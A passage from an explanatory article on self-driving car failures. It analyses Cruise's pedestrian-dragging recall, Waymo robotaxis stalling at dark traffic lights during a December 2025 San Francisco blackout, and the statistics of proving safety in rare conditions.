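California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one stated reason for the suspension was its failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless fleet, and it then recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The update changed only the collision detection subsystem, and Cruise says a car with the update would have remained stationary in the same situation. Of the three cases, this comes closest to a controlled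 comparison, though Cruise was assessing its own product. NHTSA, the federal regulator, quotes the recall report when describing the defect, so its summary does not independently confirm the cause.

This is a clear case of failure outside design conditions. According to Cruise, the defect was that its rule for choosing a response gave the wrong answer when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. The recall report does not state whether the subsystem was a learned model or which collisions its developers used to build it. The case therefore does not show that a network failed because its training data lacked such a collision.

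### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went out, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. During this outage, so many cars asked at once that requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo reports that its cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

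Each check is reasonable for a single car. But the arrangement depends on few cars needing help at once, and a large power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem. As an invented example, suppose that cars reach 40 dark signals a minute, that a quarter of them ask for confirmation, and that 12 remote workers each handle one request a minute. The workers then receive 10 requests a minute and can handle 12. If the outage spreads and cars reach 60 dark signals a minute, the workers receive 15 requests a minute and the backlog grows by three a minute. After an hour, 180 cars are waiting, and the last car in the queue will wait 15 minutes.

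In this example, Waymo could prevent the backlog by having only an eighth of the cars send requests, or by employing 16 workers. The backlog depends on both the driving policy, which determines how many requests arrive, and the staffing, which determines how many the company can answer. Dividing the blame would require knowing how many requests the cars sent, how many workers were on duty and how long the replies took. Waymo's account includes none of these numbers.

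At a city hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain testified that the cars coped with the early stages of the blackout but had trouble as it continued into the evening. The Voice of San Francisco reports that he blamed the scale of the outage "coupled with our system's cautious approach". If the same software handled the same kind of dark signal in the afternoon, the cars probably did not fail in the evening because they could not recognise it. The comparison is imperfect because traffic also became heavier and police began to direct it by hand at some junctions.

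Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal regulator, also emphasised capacity, calling in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) for rules that would require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Their explanation fits the evidence, but the policy also contributed, since it made the cars depend on a reply they may not have needed.

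Stopped robotaxis could also cause others to stop. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some were blocking others, and that clearing them might require moving particular cars first. A system that treats every car as independent may handle this poorly. The fleet's own actions were changing the conditions it faced, as a cloned policy's mistakes do.

The overload also affected emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that in at least one case emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes. According to Mass Transit (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The company paused its service at 6 p.m.

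The number of stalled cars is uncertain. Local News Matters reports more than 1,500, but Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the Bay Area fleet at just over 800. The larger figure probably counts stops rather than cars. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer and about 60 cars that people had to move by hand.

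Waymo has since changed the policy. Jain explains in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark signals need not contact remote workers. This removes the source of the backlog, but it also removes a human check when junctions are unusually chaotic. The change also applies only to power cuts. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars blocked traffic for hours the following July, after their batteries ran out in holiday gridlock.

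The power cut is a partial example of failure under distribution shift. The cars and remote staff together faced a load that the system's designers had not planned for, but the evidence does not show that the cars' driving model misjudged the dark traffic signals.

### Overall safety and rare events

Cases like these become public because something went visibly wrong. Nobody publishes a report on a car that handled an unfamiliar situation well, so the share of failures among published cases doesn't show how often controllers fail in such situations. The parties that know most may also have reasons to disclose little. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" when California's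 utilities regulator asked about obstructed emergency vehicles.

A regulator's order does not establish a technical cause either. In November 2026, the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on California freeways, and the company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Distribution shift is a plausible cause because construction zones change the layout of a road, but a car might also fail in a type of construction zone that was common in its training data.

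*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. The article also summarises a CNN investigation that found new problems, including disruption of emergency responses. Both can be true, because injury statistics do not count cases where a car blocks a fire engine without a collision.

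An average can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose a robotaxi has one injury crash per million miles in ordinary conditions and 100 per million in unusual ones, which make up a thousandth of its miles. Its overall rate is about 1.1 per million. If human drivers average 2, the robotaxi is safer overall despite its high crash rate in unusual conditions.

Cruise's is the only one of the three cases with an estimated failure rate. After reviewing its driving records and running simulations, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a rate would be hard to confirm with road tests. If no collision of this kind occurs in n miles, and every mile carries the same independent risk, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n per mile. Showing that the rate is below one in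 10 million miles therefore takes about 30 million miles without such a collision, and showing that it is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million.

The 7,000 crossings on 20 December 2025 count as roughly one trial of how Waymo's fleet copes with a large blackout, because they all took place during the same outage, with the same remote staff and the same backlog. The more than 100 million miles Waymo had driven without a driver by that month don't measure how well the fleet handles a power cut.
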